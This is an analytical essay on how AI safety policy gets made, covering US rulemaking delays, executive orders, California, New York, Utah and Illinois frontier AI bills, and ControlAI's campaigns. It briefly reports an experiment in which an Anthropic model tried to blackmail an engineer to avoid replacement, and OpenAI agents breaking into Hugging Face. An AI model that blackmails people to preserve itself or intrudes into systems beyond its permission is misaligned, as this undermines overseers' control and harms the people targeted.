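Suppose Congress let the Commerce Department require AI developers to report serious incidents. The department would first draft a proposed rule and estimate its costs and benefits, which might take a year. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews significant rules, normally for up to 90 days. The department would then publish the proposal and invite public comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. It must consider the comments and answer the important ones, so the final text might take another nine months.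 The White House could then review the rule again for 90 days. A major rule generally can't take effect until 60 days after publication.

That adds up to about 31 months. The drafting times are guesses, but they aren't especially pessimistic. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office examined 16 rules and found that they took an average of about four years. The quickest took about a year and the slowest nearly 14.

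Companies can sue once the rule is final. They might argue that the department lacked authority, ignored evidence or failed to answer serious objections. A court may suspend the rule while it considers the case, which can take a year or more.

Congress can also cancel a recent rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Senate needs only a simple majority, and the agency can't issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it. A new Congress can usually cancel rules issued since about the previous August, so a president who expects to lose power has about 42 months to write rules, not 48. If the head of the department took office six months into the term and started on the incident rule at once, the department would publish it about seven months before that cutoff, and one serious dispute between agencies could use up that time.

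Agencies can issue some rules much faster than others. Export controls are largely exempt from the usual notice and comment process, so the Commerce Department can issue an "interim final rule" with legal force and take comments afterwards. A newcomer can't estimate how long a proposal will take without knowing which law the agency would use.

Agencies and presidents also have several instruments that resemble rules but have much less force.

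| Instrument | Whom it binds | How a new administration can undo it | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Anyone the underlying law covers | Usually by writing another rule | Chip export controls |
| Guidance or policy statement | Nobody directly, though it shows how an agency reads the law | By withdrawing it | The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy |
| Voluntary standard | Only those who adopt it or accept it in a contract | By revising or abandoning it | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |
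| Executive order | Federal agencies | By signing another order | Biden's AI order of October 2023 |

People with government experience can blur these distinctions too. Tantum Collins, who worked on AI at OSTP under Biden, said in a quick list of agencies that NIST "does regulatory stuff," though it mostly writes voluntary standards.

### What former officials advise

Collins, Ball and other former officials have said a lot about how government works, but very little about AI safety newcomers. Their most consistent advice is to arrive with a finished idea, because officials have no time to develop one. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball describes an ordinary morning when he might have two hours to approve a speech a State Department official was about to give in Indonesia, while another department wanted to know how to spend $27 million in leftover technology funds. A new staffer might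 get 20 or 30 minutes to think about such a request on the first day, and five by the end of the first month.

Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, had a similar experience. He told ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he and others joined the administration already convinced that computing power would matter. They spent 2021 and 2022 putting chip export controls in place and finished before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Buchanan and Ball served presidents who disagreed about much, so their agreement on this point is fairly good evidence. But both are describing their own successes, and we hear less from officials who arrived with a finished idea and failed to get it adopted.

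Outsiders can supply some of the detail that officials have no time to produce. The request for public input on the Action Plan drew a little over 10,000 comments, and Ball told Statecraft that some were extremely useful, including specific, practical ones about power for data centres. He also said that the parts of executive orders that agencies carry out are the ones with deadlines. His interviewer recalled that Tom Kalil, the second most senior official in Obama's OSTP, used to tell staff to "own the paper", because whoever keeps the document runs the project. These accounts suggest that a newcomer could help by offering a draft that names an agency, a legal basis and a date.

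Only a few of these remarks are about the AI safety community. Collins thinks some people worried about extinction talk as though nothing else matters, and he can see why this annoys others. In *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he advises technical experts to read political news and policy documents and to cut down on philosophical abstraction. He also warns that no single office is responsible for AI, so a newcomer may have to find several. He admits he knows almost nothing about Congress beyond what is in the news.

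Ball is more critical. He told 80,000 Hours that most of the community's proposals are premature, and that other interests might take over a regulator set up to prevent catastrophes. A teachers' union, for example, might press it to keep AI out of classrooms. This is a serious objection to creating a new agency, but it doesn't show that the agency's supporters misunderstand government, since they may have considered the danger and accepted it.

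Ball isn't a neutral judge, either. He served an administration that opposes AI regulation, and in June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a team on frontier AI policy and the company's governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). These ties are a reason to be careful with his views on regulation, but his account of how slowly agencies clear a document is easier to trust because OpenAI gains nothing obvious from it.

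### The Biden order of October 2023

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covered eight areas, including safety, privacy, civil rights and jobs. In Popular Science's *Here's what to know about President Biden's sweeping AI executive order*, Buchanan explained this breadth by comparing AI policy to a decathlon, in which "we don't get to pick and choose which events we do." A newcomer who cared only about catastrophic risk had to share the order with many other groups.

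Most of the order gave instructions to agencies, but the part that mattered most to the AI safety community required developers of the most powerful models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans and safety tests. That requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the government broad powers over private companies. Another Fortune article called the order "legally binding," in contrast to the voluntary promises companies had made three months earlier.

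That was true of the reporting duty, but the duty was easy to overstate. The order did not require models to meet NIST's safety standards before release, although Popular Science told readers it did. NIST's guidelines were voluntary, and a developer could report an alarming test result and still release the model.

Critics quickly made the use of emergency powers their main target. In January 2024, days before the first major deadlines, industry lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were attacking the reporting requirement, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). At a U.S. House hearing, one member argued that Congress "wisely has not authorized" the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies.

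In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports regular, but it didn't finish it before Biden left office. The order was revoked less than 15 months after it was signed, about half the time the hypothetical incident rule would take.

The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's AI executive order, as MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order* notes, and Trump did so within hours of returning to the White House. Three days later, he told officials to look for actions taken under it that conflicted with his own policy. Revoking the order didn't automatically undo those actions, and Baker McKenzie's *AI tug-of-war* explains that the effect varied by measure. The AI Safety Institute at NIST, for example, survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

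Biden had also signed an order on data centres and other AI infrastructure in January 2025. It was not among the orders Trump revoked on his first day, according to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, but he rescinded it that July.

### Did the order cost the AI safety community Republican support?

Green-Lowe thinks it was careless to push for an executive order that only one party supported. He argues that the order would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly, so advocates still needed Congress to pass further measures, and bypassing Congress made that harder. He would have wanted some Republicans to endorse the policy publicly first.

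In an online discussion of his argument, one reader said the order had drawn attention to safety testing at the AI companies and made it easier to talk about regulating how companies train models. The reader added that a company that has to report a bad test result has a strong reason to fix the problem. A second reader thought Republicans did oppose whatever Biden had supported, but only weakly.

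Green-Lowe's own experience supports the second reader's view more than his criticism does. He said the Republican staffers he met in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were mostly waiting to learn the new administration's position. Since then, the administration has kept a federal unit for testing advanced models, and the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits, has had a Republican sponsor. If the order turned Republicans against safety testing, the effect doesn't seem to have lasted.

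Green-Lowe's argument about durability is stronger, since a bill passed with votes from both parties would have been much harder to undo than an order. But Congress was so unproductive that such a bill had little chance of passing. The order probably reduced support less than he suggests, and by the time Trump revoked it, it had achieved less than its admirers had hoped.

### The AI diffusion rule

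The Biden administration's last major chip policy was a rule, which should have been harder to reverse than an executive order. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department released its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Under the framework, eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, countries such as China remained largely cut off, and most others faced limits on how many they could import. The rule also restricted exports of the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models.

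Because this was an export control, the department issued it as an interim final rule, without the usual comment period beforehand. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Nvidia attacked the rule immediately, and several countries in the middle group resented their status. On 13 May, two days before the deadline, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

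The chip controls that Buchanan helped put in place in 2022 have lasted much better. The Trump administration has approved large chip sales to China, but companies still need licences for them. By 2025, firms had spent more than two years adapting to the 2022 controls, while hardly anyone had started to comply with the diffusion rule. The earlier controls also had a simpler aim, which many Republicans shared.

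Ball told Statecraft that a worldwide licensing system would make sense, but that Biden's version, the diffusion rule, was too complex and "grouped the countries of the world into strange classifications that offended people." He also said that White House staff had heavily influenced Biden's chip controls, while the Trump administration tends to leave such rules to the Commerce Department. An advocate whose contacts were on Biden's White House staff would therefore have needed new ones at Commerce.

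### The order against state AI laws

Trump faced the same limits when he tried to use executive power against AI regulation. In December 2025, after Congress had twice declined to override state AI laws, he signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, much as Ted Cruz had tried to do through Congress.

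None of this repealed a state law. The task force can sue a state, but it has to persuade a judge that the state's law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal law. Without a preemption law from Congress, the administration has to find the conflict in federal laws written for other purposes.

The order therefore turned to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It gave the agency 90 days to explain when that ban overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Ball may be right that deadlines help, but this one didn't help much. The FTC published its statement on 1 July 2026, nearly four months late, and only as a proposal.

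The FTC's theory is that a company deceives its users if it secretly steers a model away from the accurate answers they expect, so a state law that requires this conflicts with the federal ban on deception. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) used Colorado's AI Act as an example and described such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

Critics doubted this from the start. Jung (2026) had warned in February, in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, that the agency had little power to override state laws. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argued that obeying a consumer protection law isn't deceptive. The digital rights group EFF (2026) added that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by letting the FTC judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. Miller and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws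 raises First Amendment concerns* that even some supporters of a single national standard had free speech concerns or doubted that the plan would work.

Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that, under the proposal, a company could satisfy both the FTC and a state by telling users, clearly and persistently, that its model puts state law ahead of accuracy. That makes it harder for the FTC to argue that the state and federal laws conflict. A court could still decide that the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, but it wouldn't have to defer to the FTC's opinion.

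Weak legal claims can still influence people who would rather avoid a lawsuit. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant, told News From The States that the real effect of the FTC's statement was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption." The administration also influences companies without any formal process, through what Axios' *AI+ Government* calls a "shadow AI policy" of voluntary frameworks and interventions with individual companies. A newcomer who watches only for published rules would miss this influence.

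Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The FTC's proposal came seven weeks later, so it can't have caused the change. Polis had also expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024. The lawsuits may have given legislators another reason to weaken a law that many of them already wanted to rewrite.

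## Why did some state AI safety bills fail and others pass?

While Colorado was weakening its AI Act, other states were passing laws about catastrophic risk. Safety advocates helped write, sponsor and lobby for several of these bills, and most were clearly accepted or rejected. The states are therefore a better test of practitioners' advice than Congress, where most proposals run out of time. State legislators introduced well over 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted more than 100 laws, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). But very few of New York's AI laws that year concerned catastrophic risk.

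The closest comparison is between two California AI safety bills, both written by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025.

### The veto of SB 1047

Newcomers had a large part in SB 1047. Wiener says in the podcast interview *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025) that people from AI labs and startups invited him to dinners and salons to talk about safety. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account relies mostly on anonymous supporters of the bill, one woman who briefed him hadn't known that states had senators and worked out her pitch on the drive to his office.

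In California, a bill's "sponsors" can be outside groups that help develop and promote it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used at least 10^26 computing operations. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have needed safety protocols before they began training, including a way to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk and required them to hire an independent auditor. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, its developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used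 to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

The bill passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favour it after Wiener adopted some of its suggestions. San Francisco Public Press reports that 165 companies and organisations registered opposition. Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress also criticised the bill, which Tech Policy Press describes as a blow to its prospects.

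Newsom wrote in his veto message that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Astral Codex Ten calls this a pretext and points to Newsom's friends among technology investors. One of them, Ron Conway, gave $200,000 to help him survive a 2021 recall election and apparently lobbied against the bill. The blog is openly partisan, and its sources couldn't know what Newsom was thinking.

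But Newsom's later decision to sign SB 53 makes his stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 hard to accept as the main one. SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does no more than SB 1047 about small but dangerous models. Trade groups made this complaint in 2025, quoting Newsom's own experts, and he signed the bill anyway.

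### How SB 53 got a signature

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group on frontier AI. One of them, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, had campaigned against the bill, and Wiener counts two of the three as opponents of it. Wiener began SB 53 with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, CalCompute and whistleblower protections, and waited for the group's report.

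The report came out in June 2025. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the report's recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had vetoed, though it did not seriously discuss legal liability. Wiener then added rules on transparency and incident reporting to the bill. Newsom could still have vetoed it, but he would have had to explain why he was ignoring advice he had commissioned.

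Legislators substantially weakened SB 53 in its last weeks. It went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee with about 260 other bills, and the committee decided in private which could proceed. The committee passed SB 53 with amendments on 29 August, and legislators made dozens more changes by 5 September. Legislators removed the independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections.

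The bill's July draft required companies to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if the theft could lead to safety risks. The final law requires a report only if the theft causes injury or death. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards. The state may therefore learn of a theft only after someone has used the model to hurt people.

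Some late changes weakened the bill, but one broadened its definition of a catastrophe. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Wiener why a catastrophe had to involve 100 deaths, and the final text lowered the threshold to 50 deaths or serious injuries.

It is impossible to say which concession persuaded whom. Wiener's spokesman said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics had joined the discussions, but his office wouldn't explain individual edits. When San Francisco Public Press requested records, the Senate Rules Committee released letters from companies and campaigners but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

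The final votes were 57 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, so the legislature supported both bills by wide margins. The important change was the governor's decision.

The opposition was also quieter. Transformer reported that companies now complained mostly in Wiener's office instead of in newspapers. The committee's analysis lists only nine groups that opposed SB 53 or wanted it amended, but several are trade associations with many members, so the fall from 165 looks bigger than it was. The list of supporters is also an unreliable measure of strength, because it names Encode three times under slightly different names and includes the Center for AI Policy, which had already closed.

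Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and wrote that the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did. It also warned that without a law, companies might cut back their safety work to compete. OpenAI did not endorse the bill. It asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's AI code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final text met part of this request by letting a state office accept federal rules at least as strict.

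### What the two sides learned

Wiener's explanation of the change is simple. SB 1047 was a liability law and "that didn't fly", so he wrote a transparency law.

Scott Wiener denies writing SB 1047 in secret. In 2023 he published an outline and texted it to investors and technology executives, including people he expected to dislike it, and almost nobody replied. He then sent a draft to several people who later fought the bill, and some of them said it looked reasonable. There was very little debate for about three months after he introduced it. The campaign against the bill began after some popular accounts on X attacked it. Busy people often don't read a bill until it looks likely to pass, so a newcomer who consults opponents and hears nothing back may understandably mistake their silence for acceptance.

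Wiener also found that both supporters and opponents described SB 1047 as much bigger than it was. He amended it in response to criticism from open-source developers, but by then many people were arguing about inaccurate descriptions of the bill.

He also had to decide which agency would run SB 53. Companies and campaigners had favourites, and suitable agencies told him they didn't want the job. He eventually settled on the Office of Emergency Services. Newcomers who draft a model bill can easily put off this choice, but somebody has to persuade the agency to take the job or overrule its objections.

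After the veto, Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, advised safety advocates to break the bill into smaller parts, such as audits, whistleblower protection or transparency, and seek agreement on one of them. Astral Codex Ten replied that Wiener had already weakened the bill, that large technology companies had ignored the concessions, and that Ball needed to show that at least some opponents would accept a slightly weaker version.

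SB 53 mostly proved Ball right, since two of his three parts became law within a year. But the blog was partly right too, since few of the old opponents became supporters, even after the September amendments. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Transformer that "some of these folks are just never going to be happy." The concessions seem to have made opponents less determined, which was enough for the bill to pass.

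Some supporters of SB 1047 concluded that they needed allies on the left and among unions. SB 53 had support from large unions and child safety groups, but it's hard to credit them with the bill becoming law, because the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had backed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it anyway.

### New York rewrote its bill after the vote

Alex Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. He originally wanted developers to have a safety plan, get an outsider to review it, protect employees who report risks, and disclose serious incidents. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 no longer included the outside review or the employee protections, but it still banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

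Governor Kathy Hochul had until late December to act. New York governors can negotiate "chapter amendments", in which the governor signs a bill as passed and the legislature then passes a second bill to change it. No law forces the legislature to pass the second bill, but MultiState says no legislature has dared to break such an agreement. A legislature that did would have to send its next bills to a governor who no longer trusted it. Hochul has used chapter amendments on about one in seven of the bills she received, more than any of her predecessors.

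In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul crossed out the whole RAISE Act and replaced it with text almost identical to California's SB 53 (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). An anonymous source told Lapowsky that the message was "Take it or leave it" (*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*). Lapowsky's sources also said the rewrite went further than the local technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had asked.

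The sponsors won some provisions back before Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. Companies have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, and must report one even if they only reasonably believe it has happened. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and large developers pay for it. But the sponsors lost the ban on releasing dangerous models. They also lost a provision on models trained to copy larger ones, which would have helped the law cover companies such as China's DeepSeek. Hochul signed the second bill on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki.

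The main terms of the California and New York texts were as follows.

| Text | Who has the main duties | Ban on releasing dangerous models | Independent audits | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models that cost over $100m to train | Yes | Yes | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| SB 53 | Developers with over $500m in revenue | No | No | $1m per violation |
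| RAISE Act, as passed | Developers that spent over $100m on training compute | Yes | No | $10m, then $30m |
| RAISE Act, after amendment | Developers with over $500m in revenue | No | No | $1m, then $3m |

The first fine under SB 1047 could have reached $50 million for a model that cost $500 million in computing to train, while the limit under SB 53 is $1 million.

Hochul had most of the bargaining power because the legislature had already voted. She could wait six months and then offer the sponsors a choice between her text and a veto, which New York legislators rarely override.

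The sponsors had little to lose by refusing Hochul's opening offer, which was a copy of California's law. The companies already had to follow those rules in California, so a copy would mainly have let New York's attorney general punish them too. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between that and a veto. Having so little to lose may be why the sponsors got some provisions back. Hochul also had a reason to sign something. President Trump had just issued his order against state AI laws, and she wanted to show that New York would act where Washington hadn't.

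Her reasons for asking for so much are less clear. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval message, in which she said the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity." One source thought a super PAC's attack on Bores had scared her. She asked for the changes even though Bores had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for her campaign. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions.

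Newcomers would do better to start negotiating with the governor's staff before the vote, while the sponsors can still change the bill to meet an objection. They may also want to include a provision they are willing to give up. Wiener's second bill shows the advantage of dealing with the governor early, although he also had to give up a lot.

### Utah and Illinois

Utah's HB 286, written by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, resembled SB 53 in many ways. It used the same computing and revenue thresholds, required a public safety plan from large developers, and gave companies 15 days to report an incident. Fiefia added child protection plans for popular chatbots and a right for whistleblowers to sue. A House committee approved the bill without dissent.

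On 12 February 2026, the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill then died in the Senate. The letter very probably contributed, since Republicans control that chamber and had little to gain from a fight with their own president. But Utah's legislature meets for only about seven weeks a year, so bills can also fail for lack of time. Voters don't seem to have held the bill against Fiefia. In June, he beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, though nobody has shown that AI decided the race.

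Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. This requirement starts in 2028, and neither California nor New York has one like it, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

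TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, but OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audit checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework. Companies may therefore find the audit less alarming than it sounds, since a developer with a modest framework will have less to prove.

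### Weighing the explanations

Narrowing a bill's duties clearly helps with a reluctant governor. The governors of California and New York both signed only after the release bans and large fines had been removed. But narrow duties aren't always enough, since Utah's bill was also fairly narrow and it failed. An extra duty doesn't always prevent passage either. Illinois added one that California had dropped, and its bill passed almost unanimously.

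The companies' change of attitude better explains the outcome in Illinois. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and tried to get around SB 53, but it supported SB 315. By then, SB 53 was in force and New York's law was due to take effect in 2027. SB 315 closely follows both, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so it would have added few new costs apart from the audit. Technology lobbyists had also argued in New York that state laws should be uniform. A company that already has to obey one state's rules may prefer that other states copy them. This suggests a weak first law can make a somewhat stronger one easier to pass later, which is good news for advocates who accepted SB 53 reluctantly.

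The companies' attitudes depended on the duties each bill imposed. Anthropic praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, so its endorsement came partly from the narrower text. The California comparison therefore doesn't show whether Newsom signed SB 53 because it was mild or because a leading AI company backed it.

The effect of better relationships is just as hard to isolate. Newsom's working group gave him a part in writing the policy, and when he signed SB 53, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation" (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). But the same process also changed the bill's text. Newsom signed every bill Wiener sent him in 2025, which had never happened before, so their relationship may have changed for reasons unrelated to AI.

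Public concern is a weaker explanation for California's change. In a 2024 poll whose wording was agreed on by supporters and opponents of SB 1047, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. (Wiener later remembered support as close to 80%.) Newsom vetoed it anyway. Wiener admits that voters care less about AI safety than about housing or health care, which would have reduced the political risk of the veto. Concern may have grown by the time Illinois voted, but its effect would be hard to separate from that of the companies' support.

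New evidence of risk probably helped a little. In his veto message, Newsom asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 cites experiments published after the veto, including one in which an Anthropic model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. But legislators were cutting SB 53 back only months after that result came out. If evidence had been the main influence, they would likely have been adding duties to the bill.

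Party also made a difference. All three laws passed in states with Democratic governors, and the White House's opposition seems to have hurt the bill in Republican Utah but given Hochul a reason to sign hers. With so few bills, it is impossible to tell how much each influence contributed. A law that banned the release of dangerous models despite the companies' opposition would show that advocates can win without the industry's consent. The legislatures of California and New York both voted for such a ban, but their governors stopped it.

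## Should newcomers state the full risk or begin with what lawmakers already care about?

The governors of California and New York signed AI safety laws only in much milder forms than advocates first wanted. Some newcomers conclude that they should speak mildly too. They advise starting with subjects lawmakers already work on, such as deepfakes or children's online safety, and asking for small steps. Once an office relies on the newcomer, it may be willing to hear about the risk of extinction.

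Other advocates think that beginning with lawmakers' existing concerns wins support for the wrong thing. A senator who hears only about deepfakes may vote for a law against deepfakes and think that is enough. These advocates would rather say in the first meeting that advanced AI could kill everyone, and ask for action on that.

How much of the risk to describe and how much to ask for are separate choices, though the two camps often treat them as one. American politicians have tried all four combinations.

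| | Limited request | Sweeping request |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with catastrophic risk | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban on superintelligence |
| Opens with familiar harms | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Moratorium on data centres |

### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

The best-documented case for candour is ControlAI's UK campaign, which began in late 2024. The group asked parliamentarians to support a public statement, which opened by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies had called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. Supporters also called for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems.

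MPs and staffers who saw the wording early predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and about one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez briefed signed. By February 2026 the campaign had more than 100 supporters.

García Martínez opens meetings with politicians by quoting the experts' 2023 warning and handing over the list of people who signed it. The politician reads down the page, sometimes remarking on a name such as Bill Gates, and by then wants to know why these people are worried. If she opened by saying that AI could kill everyone, she expects the politician would reply "How so?", and she thinks a campaign group's policy adviser lacks the standing to answer convincingly.

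She then explains how companies develop AI, without using terms like "AGI" or "jailbreaking". She compares AI to bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to show that they are safe first. She brings press cuttings and cites a YouGov poll in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. She adapts her vocabulary to lawmakers but doesn't change the claim about extinction.

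Newcomers who state the full risk plainly have to be ready for objections. Some parliamentarians suspect technology executives of exaggerating the danger to attract investment, so García Martínez points to scientists with less to gain and to employees who risked losing millions of dollars in equity by speaking out. One parliamentarian assured her that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Others were defeatist and asked how governments could manage powerful AI when they couldn't even get videos of suicides off the internet.

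### How much the signatures prove

The campaign disproved the prediction that nobody would sign. It didn't show that candour works better than a softer message, because nobody tried a softer message on a comparable group of politicians. A statement about "serious harm" might have persuaded two-thirds of them to sign, though perhaps with less commitment. ControlAI could have tested this by randomly assigning politicians to one of the two versions.

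The one-in-three figure also leaves out everyone who declined a meeting. If one in five of the people García Martínez approached had agreed to see her, the signatories would be about 7% of those she approached.

ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* lists more than 200 parliamentarians briefed and more than 110 British supporters, which looks like a much higher rate of support than one in three. Later briefings may have gone better, or some supporters may have signed without a briefing. The report also credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

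Signing the statement is much easier for an MP than casting a vote. An MP who signs doesn't have to defy the party whips or choose between this and another use of public money, and the statement's first sentence only reports what other people have said.

ControlAI has since asked lawmakers for something harder to agree to. It drafted a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. At least some of this support was probably more than politeness.

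But 70 people are only about 5% of the two Houses, and the government said the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under a procedure that lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. Such bills rarely pass. Without the government's support, this one was unlikely to get much further than its second reading, due on 13 November, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

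The letter also came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Some signatories might have asked for a ban even without ControlAI's briefings. Still, ControlAI had a finished bill and a long list of sympathisers when the news broke, much as supporters of chip controls had their bills ready before the Nvidia scandal.

### The American results

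Candour faces more obstacles in Congress. A legislative assistant usually hears the case before the member does, and a member who calls for strict rules may face attacks from an AI super PAC. ControlAI reports giving more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, and it has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. These numbers measure the group's effort, and it reports no American equivalent of the British signatures.

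The clearest result so far of stating the full risk in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in late September. ControlAI advised on the bill, according to the Turkish news site Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that it would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison.

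This goes well beyond what ControlAI says it wants. Its founder, Miotti, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group had shared its own draft bill with offices in both parties, and that the draft would prohibit superintelligence but allow other AI development. Stating the full risk doesn't guarantee that a bill will match the message, because the lawmaker who champions it has goals too.

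It doesn't solve the drafting problem either. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the Sanders bill would ban. Sobel's bill instead bases its definition on whether a system could seriously damage national security by making human authorities ineffective. Under either bill, someone would have to judge what a system can do, and a company will dispute the answer.

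The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the ban as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, although several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters in the House, wants it to be a priority when Democrats take control in January.

### What translation wins, and what it can lose

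Several AI safety bills with Republican sponsors in 2026 proposed much less. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, joined Josh Gottheimer on the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST develop ways to track and control AI agents. But the danger was still explicit in these bills. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk".

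A limited request isn't always safer. When the House Democrats' AI commission rejected the Great American AI Act in June, its leaders said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*, 2026). The draft would also have preempted state laws, so its limited scope probably wasn't the only reason they rejected it.

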